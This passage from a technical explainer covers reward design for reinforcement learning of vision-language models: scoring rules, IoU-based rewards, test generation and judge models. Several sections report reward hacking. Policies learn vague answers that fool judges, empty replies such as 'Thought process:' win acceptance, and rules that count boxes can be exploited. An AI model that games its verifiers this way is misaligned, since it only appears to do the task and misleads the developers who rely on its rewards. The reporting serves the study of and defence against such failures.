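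Moonshot also made a short-answer version of Kimi k1.5 in a separate phase after the main training. In this phase, Moonshot applied the length reward and sharply lowered the maximum response length, even though this would penalize some responses that might have been correct. The short model scored 60.8 on AIME 2024, a math competition, using an average of 3,272 tokens, while the long-reasoning version scored 77.5. The short model used tokens more efficiently than versions made by other methods, such as averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-answer model.

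### Making the policy answer when it runs out of room

Every training run needs a maximum response length. If the policy is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, it normally gets a reward of zero because it has given no answer. The GLM-V Team points out that the reasoning may have been sound up to that point, especially on a hard question. A zero then wastes the computation and adds noise to training, because the policy learns to avoid steps that could have led to the right answer.

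Zhipu's solution is forced answering. The software inserts the token that ends the reasoning, the policy writes a final answer, and the verifier scores that answer as usual. The team reports that this also teaches the policy to answer after any amount of thinking, so users can limit how long it thinks, but gives no figures for this benefit.

When all the rollouts in a group are correct, Moonshot's length reward formula gives the longest one the lowest reward. Forced answering on its own gives that rollout the same reward as the others, even if the software had to interrupt it. During Moonshot's main training, when a rollout reaches the token limit for one iteration, the system saves the unfinished text and continues it in the next instead of cutting off useful work.

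*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions using text and images, is stricter. It penalizes turns that use up their token allowance without producing a correct answer or an action such as a search, and searches that repeat or closely resemble earlier ones. These penalties discourage wasted computation, but the first can also punish sound reasoning that needed more tokens, which Zhipu wanted to avoid.

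Forced answering carries the opposite risk, because an interrupted policy may have to guess. If it has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, about one in four unfinished chains of thought will earn the full reward, whether or not the reasoning was leading towards the correct answer. The method therefore depends on removing easily guessed questions before training.

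## Rules that score answers in each visual domain

After the software finds the final answer, it compares it with the reference, and the right comparison depends on the task. If the reference is 43 and the policy writes 43.0 in a math problem, the reward should be 1 because the numbers are equal. But if the task is to copy the text in an image, the policy has added two characters that aren't there.

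Zhipu scores text recognition with the formula

reward = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Turning 43 into 43.0 takes two insertions, and the longer text has four characters, so the reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. An answer of 48 would also get 0.5, because one of its two characters is wrong, although it would get 0 in a math problem.

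The pair 43 and 43.0 is the GLM-V Team's own example of why a single rule can't serve every domain. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* sets out a rule for each of its twelve domains:

| Domain | How Zhipu scores the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Numbers with Sympy and a tolerance, other answers by exact match or judge model | 0 or 1 |
| Physics | Judge model if the answer has physical units, otherwise as in math | 0 or 1 |
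| Chemistry | Judge model if the answer has chemical units, otherwise as in math | 0 or 1 |
| Long documents | Judge model | 0 or 1 |
| Charts | Numbers as in math, except years; text by exact match, then judge model | 0 or 1 |
| Text recognition | Edit distance | 0 to 1 |
| General questions about images | Exact match with Sympy, then judge model | 0 or 1 |
| Guessing where a photograph was taken | Judge model | 0 or 1 |
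| Grounding | Share of boxes whose IoU is above a threshold | 0 to 1 |
| Spatial reasoning | Exact match with Sympy, then judge model | 0 or 1 |
| GUI agents | Action and IoU for the next step, IoU for locating elements, exact match or judge model for questions | 0 to 1 |
| Video | Exact match or judge model | 0 or 1 |

### Mathematics and science

Zhipu and ByteDance check math answers with Sympy, a Python library that treats formulas as algebra. It can subtract one formula from another and check whether the difference simplifies to zero, so it can match √8 to a reference answer of 2√2. A character-by-character comparison would mark √8 wrong. Xiaomi applies the same standard to problems with and without images, using Math-Verify, a rule-based library from Hugging Face. Moonshot gives math answers to a judge model instead.

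No algorithm can decide for every pair of formulas whether they are equal, so a symbolic check will occasionally reject a correct answer. Answers in words, which have no formula to simplify, are a more common problem. ByteDance had already filtered out complex phrases, and Zhipu kept a judge model for answers that an exact match can't settle.

Rules that score decimal answers need to allow for rounding. The value of 2√2 is about 2.8284, so a policy that answers 2.83 is off by 0.0016, although it may have solved the problem correctly. How much error to allow depends on the question. An error of 0.1% rarely matters in a measured length, but it can make a count wrong. There are exactly 1,001 ways to choose 4 items from 14, so an answer of 1,000 is wrong even though it is within 0.1%.

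In physics, Zhipu sends answers with units to a judge model, presumably because comparing only the numbers could reject a correct answer, such as 50 cm for 0.5 m, or accept a wrong one, such as 5 cm for 5 m.

### Charts and text in images

Many charts show bars or lines without printed values, so readers can only estimate the values. Zhipu therefore accepts a number from a chart if its error is small relative to the reference answer. For example, with a tolerance of 5%, a reference answer of 200 would allow any answer from 190 to 210.

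Zhipu's rule for charts makes an exception for years. If the correct answer were 2020, a 5% tolerance would accept every year from 1919 to 2121. Even a 1% tolerance would accept every year from 2000 to 2040, which covers the whole time axis of many charts.

A relative tolerance is also too strict near zero. If the reference is 0.2 on an axis that runs from 0 to 100, a 5% tolerance allows only answers from 0.19 to 0.21, and nobody could read the chart that precisely. If the reference is 0, only 0 will pass. A tolerance based on the range of the axis would avoid this. But when a chart prints its values, any tolerance is generous. At 5%, a policy that estimates 205 from the height of a bar labeled 212 would get the same reward as one that reads the label.

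Text recognition has no such tolerance, but the edit distance gives partial credit for a nearly correct copy, which suits long texts. A policy that copies a 1,000-character page with ten errors gets 0.99, whereas an exact-match rule would give it 0, the same as an empty answer.

The formula also discourages padding. If a sign reads EXIT and the policy's marked answer is "The sign reads EXIT", 15 of the answer's 19 characters are extra, so the reward is only 4/19, or about 0.21. Listing several guesses is penalized too, because every extra character raises the edit distance.

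However, edit distance treats all characters alike. If an invoice has the line "Total: 1,250" and the policy copies it as "Total: 7,250", one of the twelve characters is wrong and the reward is 0.92. Writing "total" with a small t would lower the reward by the same amount, although only the first mistake changes what the customer owes. Edit distance also penalizes text in the wrong order, so a policy that copies two columns of a page perfectly but swaps them could lose most of its reward.

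### Boxes around objects

The standard measure for a predicted box is its IoU with the correct box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box is [0, 0, 10, 10] and the predicted box is [5, 0, 15, 10], where the numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges. Each box has an area of 100, and they share an area of 50. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 50 = 150, so the IoU is 50/150, or 1/3.

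MiMo-VL gives coordinates in pixels, while Seed1.5-VL uses a scale from 0 to 999 regardless of image size. IoU is a ratio of areas, so it is the same on either scale, apart from rounding.

Some tasks score a box as simply right or wrong. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a box usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the predicted box above would fail. A box the same size as the correct one passes if it is shifted horizontally by up to a third of its width. If it is shifted by the same proportion both horizontally and vertically, the limit is about 18% of its width and height.

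Zhipu's grounding reward uses a threshold, which the GLM-V Team calls τ:

reward = (number of boxes with IoU above τ) / (total number of boxes)

This gives partial credit when the policy finds some of the objects. But with one object and one predicted box, the reward can only be 0 or 1. Suppose τ is 0.5 and four rollouts have IoUs of 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.45. All four get a reward of 0, so the policy can't learn from the group that the last box was the best. Four rollouts with IoUs of 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 all get 1, so training doesn't encourage the tighter boxes either.

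Using the IoU itself as the reward would distinguish all eight boxes. *VLM-R1* (2025) notes that this works directly for finding a described object, because the annotations contain the correct box. *Visual RFT* (2025) designs a different rule for each perception task and uses IoU for object detection.

However, IoU is 0 for any predicted box that doesn't overlap the correct one, no matter how far away it is. If the correct box is [0, 0, 10, 10], the predicted boxes [20, 0, 30, 10] and [90, 0, 100, 10] both have an IoU of 0.

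Xiaomi uses generalized IoU, which subtracts a penalty for empty space between the boxes:

generalized IoU = IoU − (area of C − area covered by the two boxes) / (area of C)

C is the smallest box that encloses both boxes. For the nearer prediction, C is [0, 0, 30, 10], with an area of 300. The two boxes cover 200 of it, leaving 100 empty, so the generalized IoU is 0 − 100/300 = −1/3. For the farther prediction, C has an area of 1,000, so the generalized IoU is 0 − 800/1,000 = −0.8. The nearer prediction now scores higher, so the policy can learn from the difference. The overlapping boxes in the earlier example leave no empty space in C, so their generalized IoU equals their IoU of 1/3.

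### From negative scores to rewards

According to the *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, Xiaomi normalizes all rewards to the range from 0 to 1. Generalized IoU runs from −1 to 1, and the description of the rewards doesn't explain how Xiaomi converts the negative values. The choice matters:

| Predicted box | IoU | Generalized IoU | Reward if negative values become 0 | Reward if the range is shifted and halved |
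|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 0, 15, 10] | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| [20, 0, 30, 10] | 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| [90, 0, 100, 10] | 0 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |

The main advantage of generalized IoU is that it distinguishes near misses from far ones. Setting negative values to zero would lose that distinction, while adding 1 to every value and dividing by 2 would keep it.

But keeping the negative values also favors oversized boxes when the policy is unlikely to locate the object. Suppose the image measures 100 by 100 and the correct box is [0, 0, 10, 10]. A box around the whole image has an IoU of 0.01 and, since it encloses the correct box, a generalized IoU of 0.01 as well. A box of the correct size scores 1 in the right place and −0.8 at the far side of the image. If the policy chooses the right place with probability p and the far side otherwise, its average score is p − 0.8(1 − p), which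 is above 0.01 only if p is more than 0.45. At lower probabilities, a box around the whole image scores higher on average.

With plain IoU, a wrong guess carries no penalty, so the precise guess is better whenever p is above 0.01. The near-miss signal is therefore most useful for a policy that can already roughly locate the object. Shifting and halving the scores doesn't affect this comparison, because it changes every option's score in the same way.

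Xiaomi's model scored 85.7% on RefCOCO, a test of locating described objects, before reinforcement learning and 89.6% after. The test counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. The model trained on many other tasks in the same run, so these scores don't isolate the effect of generalized IoU.

### Exploiting a rule that counts boxes

An exact formula can still reward the wrong behavior, especially when the policy can draw any number of boxes. Zhipu's formula divides by the "total" number of boxes, which could mean the predicted boxes or the reference boxes. The policy could exploit the formula under either reading, but in different ways.

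Suppose an image contains four cups. If the total means predicted boxes, a policy can get a reward of 1 by drawing one box around the easiest cup and ignoring the others. It could also draw the same box four times, unless the verifier matches each cup with only one prediction. If the total means reference boxes, the policy can draw twenty boxes and still get 1 as long as four of them fit the cups.

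Evaluators of object detection have a standard way to count extra and missing boxes. In the scheme that *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* describes, only the best prediction for each object counts as correct. Duplicates and boxes that match nothing are false positives, and objects without a matching box are false negatives. The F1 score combines these counts:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false positives + false negatives)

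| Answer for four cups | Correct boxes / predicted boxes | Cups found / cups in the image | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct box | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| The same correct box four times | 1 without one-to-one matching | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Twenty boxes, four of them correct | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Four correct boxes and no others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the complete answer gets an F1 score of 1. For an image without any cups, the survey's scheme gives 1 if the policy draws no boxes and 0 if it draws any, so a policy can't gain by always drawing boxes.

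F1 can still reward guessing. Suppose the policy has correctly boxed three of the four cups, which gives an F1 of 6/7, or about 0.86, and is uncertain where the fourth is. A correct extra box would raise the score to 1, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.75, so guessing raises the expected score if the box has more than about a 43% chance of being right. If the reward measured only the share of cups found, any chance above zero would be enough.

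### Points, clicks and interface actions

For some grounding questions, the model answers with a point instead of a box. Xiaomi gives a reward if the point falls inside the correct box. This suits many GUI tasks, since clicking anywhere on a button usually has the same effect.

The test works less well for objects that don't fill their boxes. The box around a ladder leaning against a wall contains mostly wall, so a point can pass without touching the ladder. Large targets are also easy to hit by chance. On a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel screenshot, a random point has a 0.1% chance of hitting a 50 by 20 pixel button, but a 25% chance of hitting a dialog that fills a quarter of the screen. The test also gives a point one pixel outside the button the same reward as one at the opposite edge of the screen.

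Zhipu also trains its models to choose the next action in an interface. The verifier checks both the action and its location, using IoU for the location, because clicking on a search box and typing into it are different actions at the same location. For tasks that only require locating an element, IoU is enough.

Actions are harder to score than locations because a user can often reach the same result in several ways. A person might save a file through a menu, a button or a keyboard shortcut. If the reference contains only the button, a rule that compares actions will give a low reward to the other two. Checking whether the file was saved would be fairer, but it requires a working copy of the program instead of a screenshot.

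### Events in videos

For finding an event in a video, Xiaomi asks the policy for a start and end time and rewards it with the IoU between its interval and the correct one. If an event lasts from 0:20 to 0:40 and the policy answers 0:30 to 0:50, the intervals overlap for 10 seconds and together cover 30 seconds, so the reward is 1/3. If the policy answered with the whole of a five-minute video, it would get a reward of 20/300, or about 0.07.

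The same error lowers the reward much more for a short event. If the predicted interval is two seconds late, the reward is 38/42, or 0.90, for an event of 40 seconds, but only 2/6, or 0.33, for one of four seconds. Xiaomi's time format uses whole seconds, which limits the reward for very short events if the reference is more precise. For an event from 12.5 to 14.5 seconds, the best possible answer is 12 to 15, with an IoU of 0.67.

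The mean IoU of Xiaomi's model on Charades-STA, a test of finding described events in videos, rose from 38.5% to 50.0% during reinforcement learning. Zhipu's table lists no IoU for video, only exact matching and a judge model.

### Counting, puzzles and spotting differences

Xiaomi computes the reward for counting by comparing the predicted count with the correct one. Its model's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 90.4% on CountBench but stayed at 79.4% on PixmoCount, another counting test.

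ByteDance generated more than 20,000 visual puzzles with solutions, including graph problems and tasks that require identifying a pattern. A program compares the policy's boxed answer with the solution as text, without converting it to a formula. This is stricter than the Sympy check for math, but ByteDance creates the puzzles and can choose solutions with only one natural spelling.

ByteDance Seed also generates instructions that can be checked with a regular expression, a pattern that a text either matches or doesn't. For an instruction such as "describe the picture in exactly three bullet points", a pattern could count the bullets. It wouldn't check whether the descriptions were true, so three bullets about a different picture would pass. The *First Release of Seed VLM Tech Report* describes these checks as constraint validation, as distinct from matching an answer.

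For the spot-the-differences game, ByteDance creates the differences automatically, so it knows where they are without human labels. One method hides part of a photograph and has an image generator fill the gap. ByteDance then discards pairs whose new content looks too much like the original, because a policy could otherwise lose reward for missing a difference too slight to see. The other method produces subtler changes by editing properties of vector graphics, such as line width or shape size.

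### Tests for computer programs

Moonshot's most detailed rule is for programming problems, where the policy gets a reward if its program passes a set of tests. Many problems on the web come without tests, and *Kimi k1.5* explains how the team generated them for those that already had correct solutions.

The base version of Kimi k1.5 uses the problem and the instructions for CYaRon, a library that produces test data, to write a generator that creates 50 tests. Moonshot runs each test on ten submissions that should be correct, and keeps the test if at least seven of them give matching results. It keeps the problem if at least nine of the ten submissions pass all the remaining tests.

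The two conditions catch different faults. If correct programs disagree on a test, it probably has invalid input or depends on something the problem leaves open. Small disagreements on separate tests can also disqualify a problem. Suppose two of the same ten submissions each fail a different test. Nine submissions agree on each of these tests, so both tests are valid, but only eight pass the full set, so Moonshot drops the problem.

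In a sample of 1,000 contest problems, 323 entered the training set. About 614 didn't need a special judge, a program written for a single problem to recognize several valid outputs. A generator produced at least 40 valid tests for 463 of these.

This procedure confirms that correct programs pass, but it doesn't check whether the tests reject wrong ones. If a generator produces only short lists for a sorting problem, a program that is far too slow for long lists will pass every test. Also running some submissions known to be wrong would show how many mistakes the tests can detect.

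### When to give partial credit

The reward in Kimi k1.5 is always 0 or 1, so a program that passes 44 of 45 tests scores 0. Partial credit would make it easy to score without solving the problem. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer and the answer is "no" in half of the tests, a program that always prints "no" would score 0.5. Training could then make such programs more common as long as the policy rarely found a real solution.

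Partial credit works better for boxes than for programs. A policy can gradually correct a box with an IoU of 0.3 by moving its edges, and each small improvement raises the reward. A program that always prints "no" can't be turned into a correct solution through similar small improvements.

Counting can be scored by exact match or with partial credit. For partial credit, a developer could use the reward 1 − |error| / (correct count), which gives 0.9 to an answer of 9 when there are 10 objects. This would help with a photograph of 200 birds, where the policy might never produce the exact number and so would learn nothing from an exact-match reward. With ten objects, partial credit would mostly reward estimating when the policy could have counted.

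A graded reward also has to be accurate across its whole range, while a strict rule only has to be accurate at the boundary between right and wrong. With IoU, every small error in a hand-drawn reference box creates differences in reward, which GRPO can enlarge when it divides by the standard deviation. A threshold gives predicted boxes the same reward as long as they fall on the same side of it. None of the four reports compares a graded reward with a strict one in otherwise identical runs, so the choice rests mainly on arguments like these.

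### Testing the rules themselves

Verifiers can contain bugs, so the GLM-V Team recommends writing unit tests, small automatic checks with a known correct result, for every domain. If the reference answer is 43, a math verifier should give 43.0 a score of 1, while a text-recognition verifier should give it 0.5. A chart verifier with a 5% tolerance should accept 205 for an unlabeled bar of 200 but reject 2019 when the correct year is 2020. For grounding, testing an answer with twenty boxes on an image of four cups would show whether the verifier penalizes extra boxes.

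The team advises basing these tests on the kinds of answers the policy produces in each domain, then improving the rules wherever the tests fail. Those answers change during training as the policy learns what earns a reward, so tests written at the start may not cover later answers, such as one with twenty boxes.

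## Models that judge whether an answer matches the reference

Developers use a judge model when comparing characters or doing algebra isn't enough to match an answer to the reference. If the reference is a² − 4 and the policy writes (a + 2)(a − 2), a rule that compares characters will reject a correct answer. Sympy, a symbolic algebra library, would accept it, but algebra alone can't match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or a place name with its Chinese translation.

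Rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular ones for math, including the Math-Verify library that Xiaomi uses. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they also rejected 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers. The problem was worse with stronger policies, because they solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

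Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, cite a higher figure from a math training set, where over 38% of the answers that rules rejected were correct. This is compatible with the lower figure, which is the share of correct answers that rules reject. For example, if 800 of 1,000 answers are correct and a rule rejects 14% of those, it rejects 112 correct answers. If it also rejects all 200 wrong answers, 36% of its rejections are mistakes.

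*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with both kinds of verifier and found that a strong judge helped most when answers were hard to compare. It helped less on contest problems, where many answers are plain numbers.

### Moonshot's two judges

Moonshot trained two models to judge math answers. Both take the question, the reference answer and the policy's response as input. The first outputs a single number that indicates whether the response is correct. The second, a Kimi model, reasons step by step and then outputs its judgment in a format that software can read. Each was trained on about 800,000 examples, which for the second model included written reasoning.

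In manual spot checks, the scoring model was correct about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning judge about 98.5%, so Moonshot used the reasoning judge in training. One likely reason for the gap is that the reasoning judge can multiply out (a + 2)(a − 2) before giving a verdict, while the scoring model has to produce a score without any intermediate steps.

However, *Kimi k1.5* doesn't report how many responses the team checked. If the team checked 200 and the reasoning judge was right on 197, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be roughly 95.7% to 99.5%. The reasoning judge would still rank above the scoring model, whose interval would end at about 89%.

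The accuracy figures also count accepted wrong answers and rejected correct answers together. If half of the responses are correct and the judge errs on 1.5% of all responses, the share of wrong answers that receive the reward can range from 0%, when every error is a rejected correct answer, to 3%, when every error is an accepted wrong answer.

Both figures are for math only. The paper's system diagram shows four reward models, labeled code, math, K-12 and vision, but the text explains only how Moonshot scores math and code. It doesn't describe how the vision model works, how accurate it is or whether it receives the image. A judge often doesn't need the image, because the reference answer already contains the relevant fact. But if the reference is "bowl" and the policy answers "the blue dish", the judge needs the image to check whether they mean the same object.

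### ByteDance's comparison on difficult cases

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) reports a similar comparison for a text-only model from ByteDance Seed. The first judge, Seed-Verifier, follows principles written by people and answers yes or no. The second, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, reasons before it answers. ByteDance trained it by reinforcement learning, treating judging as another task with a checkable answer.

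On 456 human-labeled examples, the first judge made about 79 errors (82.7% accuracy) and the second about 3 (99.3%). But ByteDance chose these examples because the first judge handled them inconsistently, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers. On the training examples, both judges scored above 98%.

The first judge sometimes output "yes" and sometimes "no" for the same pair of equal answers, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288. Two rollouts with the same correct answer could therefore get opposite advantages.

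The second judge uses much more computation. ByteDance considers this worthwhile, partly because it believes detailed reasoning makes the judge harder to hack. The accuracy test doesn't prove this, since a judge can be accurate on ordinary answers and still accept one that exploits its weaknesses.

### Zhipu's fallback judge

For general image questions and spatial reasoning, Zhipu uses a judge model only when exact matching fails, and gives the model a domain-specific prompt.

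This order saves computation, but because an answer passes if either check accepts it, the judge can correct only the rule's false rejections. No later check catches a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

Huang and colleagues measured the benefit of this design on text-only math. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using Math-Verify, with a small reasoning model as the fallback judge. Its average score on six benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 using Math-Verify alone, and training took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where rule-based checking rejected more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

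### Answers too vague to be wrong

In pilot experiments, the GLM-V Team found that vague answers could fool some judges and earn high rewards, according to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*. After more than 500 training iterations with a carelessly designed verifier, the policy answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light".

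Both answers can be true. If the reference is 7, the correct number is between 0 and 10, and a speed of 0.99c is close to the speed of light. A judge that checks for contradictions between the answer and the reference will find none. The first answer also includes the word "correct", which may sway a judge that treats it as evidence. But the policy can give that same answer to every counting question where the count is small, without using the image.

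GRPO strengthens this habit most on questions the policy can't solve. Suppose all eight rollouts for a counting question fail to give the right number, but one gives the vague answer and the judge accepts it. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. Once the policy always gives the vague answer, an occasional exact count earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor it.

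A stricter prompt must require the answer to be at least as specific as the reference. One test is whether a reader who saw only the answer could work out the reference. The reader can work out 0.5 m from "50 cm", but "between 0 and 10" leaves eleven possible whole numbers. For a photograph taken in Lyon, "a street in Lyon" should pass and "a city in Europe" should fail. The prompt should also require the judge to reject ranges and lists of alternatives unless the question asks for them, and to ignore any claims in the answer about its own correctness.

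For counting questions, a rule is safer than any prompt, because the verifier can reject every marked answer that isn't a single number before it reaches the judge. Zhipu's exact match doesn't filter out vague answers, because answers that fail the match go on to the judge.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges also accept responses that contain no answer. They tested ten such responses on five sets of math and general reasoning questions, including a blank space, a colon, the word "Solution" and the phrase "Thought process:". The judges saw the question and the reference answer each time.

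| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The prompt for these judges already required a "no" answer for any solution that was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Strict wording is therefore not enough, and a developer has to test whether the judge follows the prompt.

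The larger Qwen model did much worse than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, overlooking the response. In support of this explanation, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 87.6% to zero when the question was removed from the prompt. On general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Moonshot's and ByteDance's judges all receive the question.

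Asking a judge to reason first gave mixed results. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. These results weaken ByteDance's argument that reasoning protects against hacking. They don't refute it, because ByteDance trained its judge to reason about answers, while these models were only prompted to.

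Huang and colleagues got a very different result for Qwen2.5-72B. In their tests, symbols, gibberish and misleading prefixes fooled it at most 1.3% of the time. They used different questions and prompts, so a judge's resistance seems to depend heavily on how the developer uses it. A low rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that the same model will be hard to fool in a new reward system.

Training a judge on examples of empty answers can help it reject them. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting seven-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and its verdicts still closely matched those of human graders. They didn't test it as the reward in a training run, where a policy could have learned to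 exploit other weaknesses.

### What a policy finds during training

Zhao and colleagues began their study after one of their runs failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge when the 7B model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On new questions, 94% of its responses were just "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all responses correct.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar failure after fine-tuning a small reasoning model to verify math answers. Among the correct answers that rules had rejected, the share this judge recognized rose from 49% to 62% with fine-tuning, and its precision also improved. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward from the judge rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, which regraded a sample of the responses, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with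 long stretches of gibberish.

The original judge, without fine-tuning, wasn't hacked in the same setup, but simple symbols fooled it about 24% of the time in a separate test. Huang and colleagues think their policy was too weak to discover the trick. A judge that wasn't hacked in one run may therefore fail with a stronger policy or a longer run.

A judge that gave its verdict without writing any reasoning resisted hacking better. When Huang and colleagues trained with xVerify-3B, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to influence the verdict. Moonshot's spot checks may therefore not have been enough to choose between its judges, because they measured accuracy but not resistance to hacking. But xVerify was also twice the size of the judge that failed and had different training data, so the experiment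 doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Repairing a judge fixes only the weaknesses the developer knows about. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which five of ten runs on a math dataset collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge on phrases known to fool it prevented these collapses, but a new search found other phrases that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

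### False acceptances and false rejections

A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer, and a false rejection gives a correct one nothing. If these errors occur at random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the probability of accepting a wrong answer and b the probability of rejecting a correct one. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a correct one 1 − b, so the average benefit of being correct is

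J = 1 − a − b

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of math problems. A rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J (1 minus the two error rates) is about 0.90. A judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.50. In theory, the policy would still learn from the judge, but more slowly. It would learn nothing if J were zero, and it would learn to give wrong answers if J were negative.

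GRPO's normalization cancels a simple correction for verifier errors. A developer who knows both error rates could replace each reward r with (r − a)/J to get the right average, but the advantages would be the same as before. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalization. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, this gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rule.

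Even when errors are random, false acceptances do somewhat more harm than false rejections. In a code-generation experiment in the same survey, two runs had a J of 0.3. The run with mostly false rejections scored 16.0 and the run with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for a run without errors.

The difference is much larger when the policy can learn what causes the error. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a verifier that was perfect except for specific errors they had planted. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used a certain math notation, the models dropped the notation and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary result, and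 accuracy fell almost to zero. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models opened with that word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, so accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse.

Another planted mistake made the verifier accept wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, which resembled Zhipu's problem. Within about 50 steps, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all rollouts then earned the full reward, and accuracy leveled off below what a perfect verifier would have achieved. The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. Training could collapse when the accepted near misses lay unevenly around the right answer, but accuracy only leveled off in a symmetrical version with more errors.

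The triangle question shows why the two errors differ. Suppose two of eight rollouts correctly answer 40 degrees. If the verifier rejects one of them, the other gets +2.65 and the rejected one only −0.38, so training still favors 40 on balance. If the verifier instead accepts both correct answers and a wrong one, all three get +1.29. Training then makes the policy produce the wrong response more often, and the verifier rewards it again.

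False acceptances are therefore worse during training if the policy can find and repeat whatever triggers them. When it can't, they may do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which weak software tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. False rejections also do lasting harm, as the 2.3-point gain from Huang and colleagues' fallback judge shows.

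These experiments used text-only tasks, so they don't show how quickly a vision-language model would find such tricks. Zhipu's pilot shows that one can find them, and a weak judge in one domain can also damage the others. Developers can check for this during training by having a stronger model regrade a sample of responses, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But a stronger model can be fooled too, so people should also read some of the accepted answers. That would have exposed the problem in Zhao and colleagues' failed run, where nearly all the accepted answers would have been the same two words.

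## Reward models for open-ended answers

When a request has no single correct answer, a reward model replaces the judge model. For example, if a user uploads a photograph of a street market and asks for a description for a blind friend, many descriptions would work, but most people could still say which of two they prefer.

| Model | Who ranks the training responses | How the reward model scores an answer | Does it see the image? |
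|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | No preference reward model described | – | – |
| MiMo-VL | Another vision-language model | On its own | Yes, if the query has one |
| Seed1.5-VL | People, plus rankings based on known answers | Against a reference answer | Yes |
| GLM-4.1V and GLM-4.5V | Not described | For following instructions and fluency | Possibly not |

### Turning comparisons into scores

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that response A is preferred to response B at

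P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, people should prefer A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%.

To build the reward model, a developer usually takes a language model that can already follow instructions and adds a layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes −log P for the preferred response in each pair. If the model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong.

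The probabilities depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 points to every response to one question would not change them. A score of 3 may therefore mean an excellent answer to one question and a poor answer to another. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo et al., 2025), a text-only study from ByteDance, argues that this can make training unstable.

If a reward model scores all answers to a question too high or too low, the effect on training depends on the algorithm. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so any amount added to all their scores cancels out, and Xiaomi's training of MiMo-VL is largely protected. ByteDance samples only one answer per question when training Seed1.5-VL, so the critic would have to learn how far the scores are shifted on each question. Comparing every answer with a reference answer to the same question avoids much of this problem.

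Bradley-Terry also assumes that preferences fit on one scale, so no set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences. For example, some people might prefer a short description to a detailed one, a detailed one to a poetic one, and a poetic one to a short one.

### Xiaomi's two reward models

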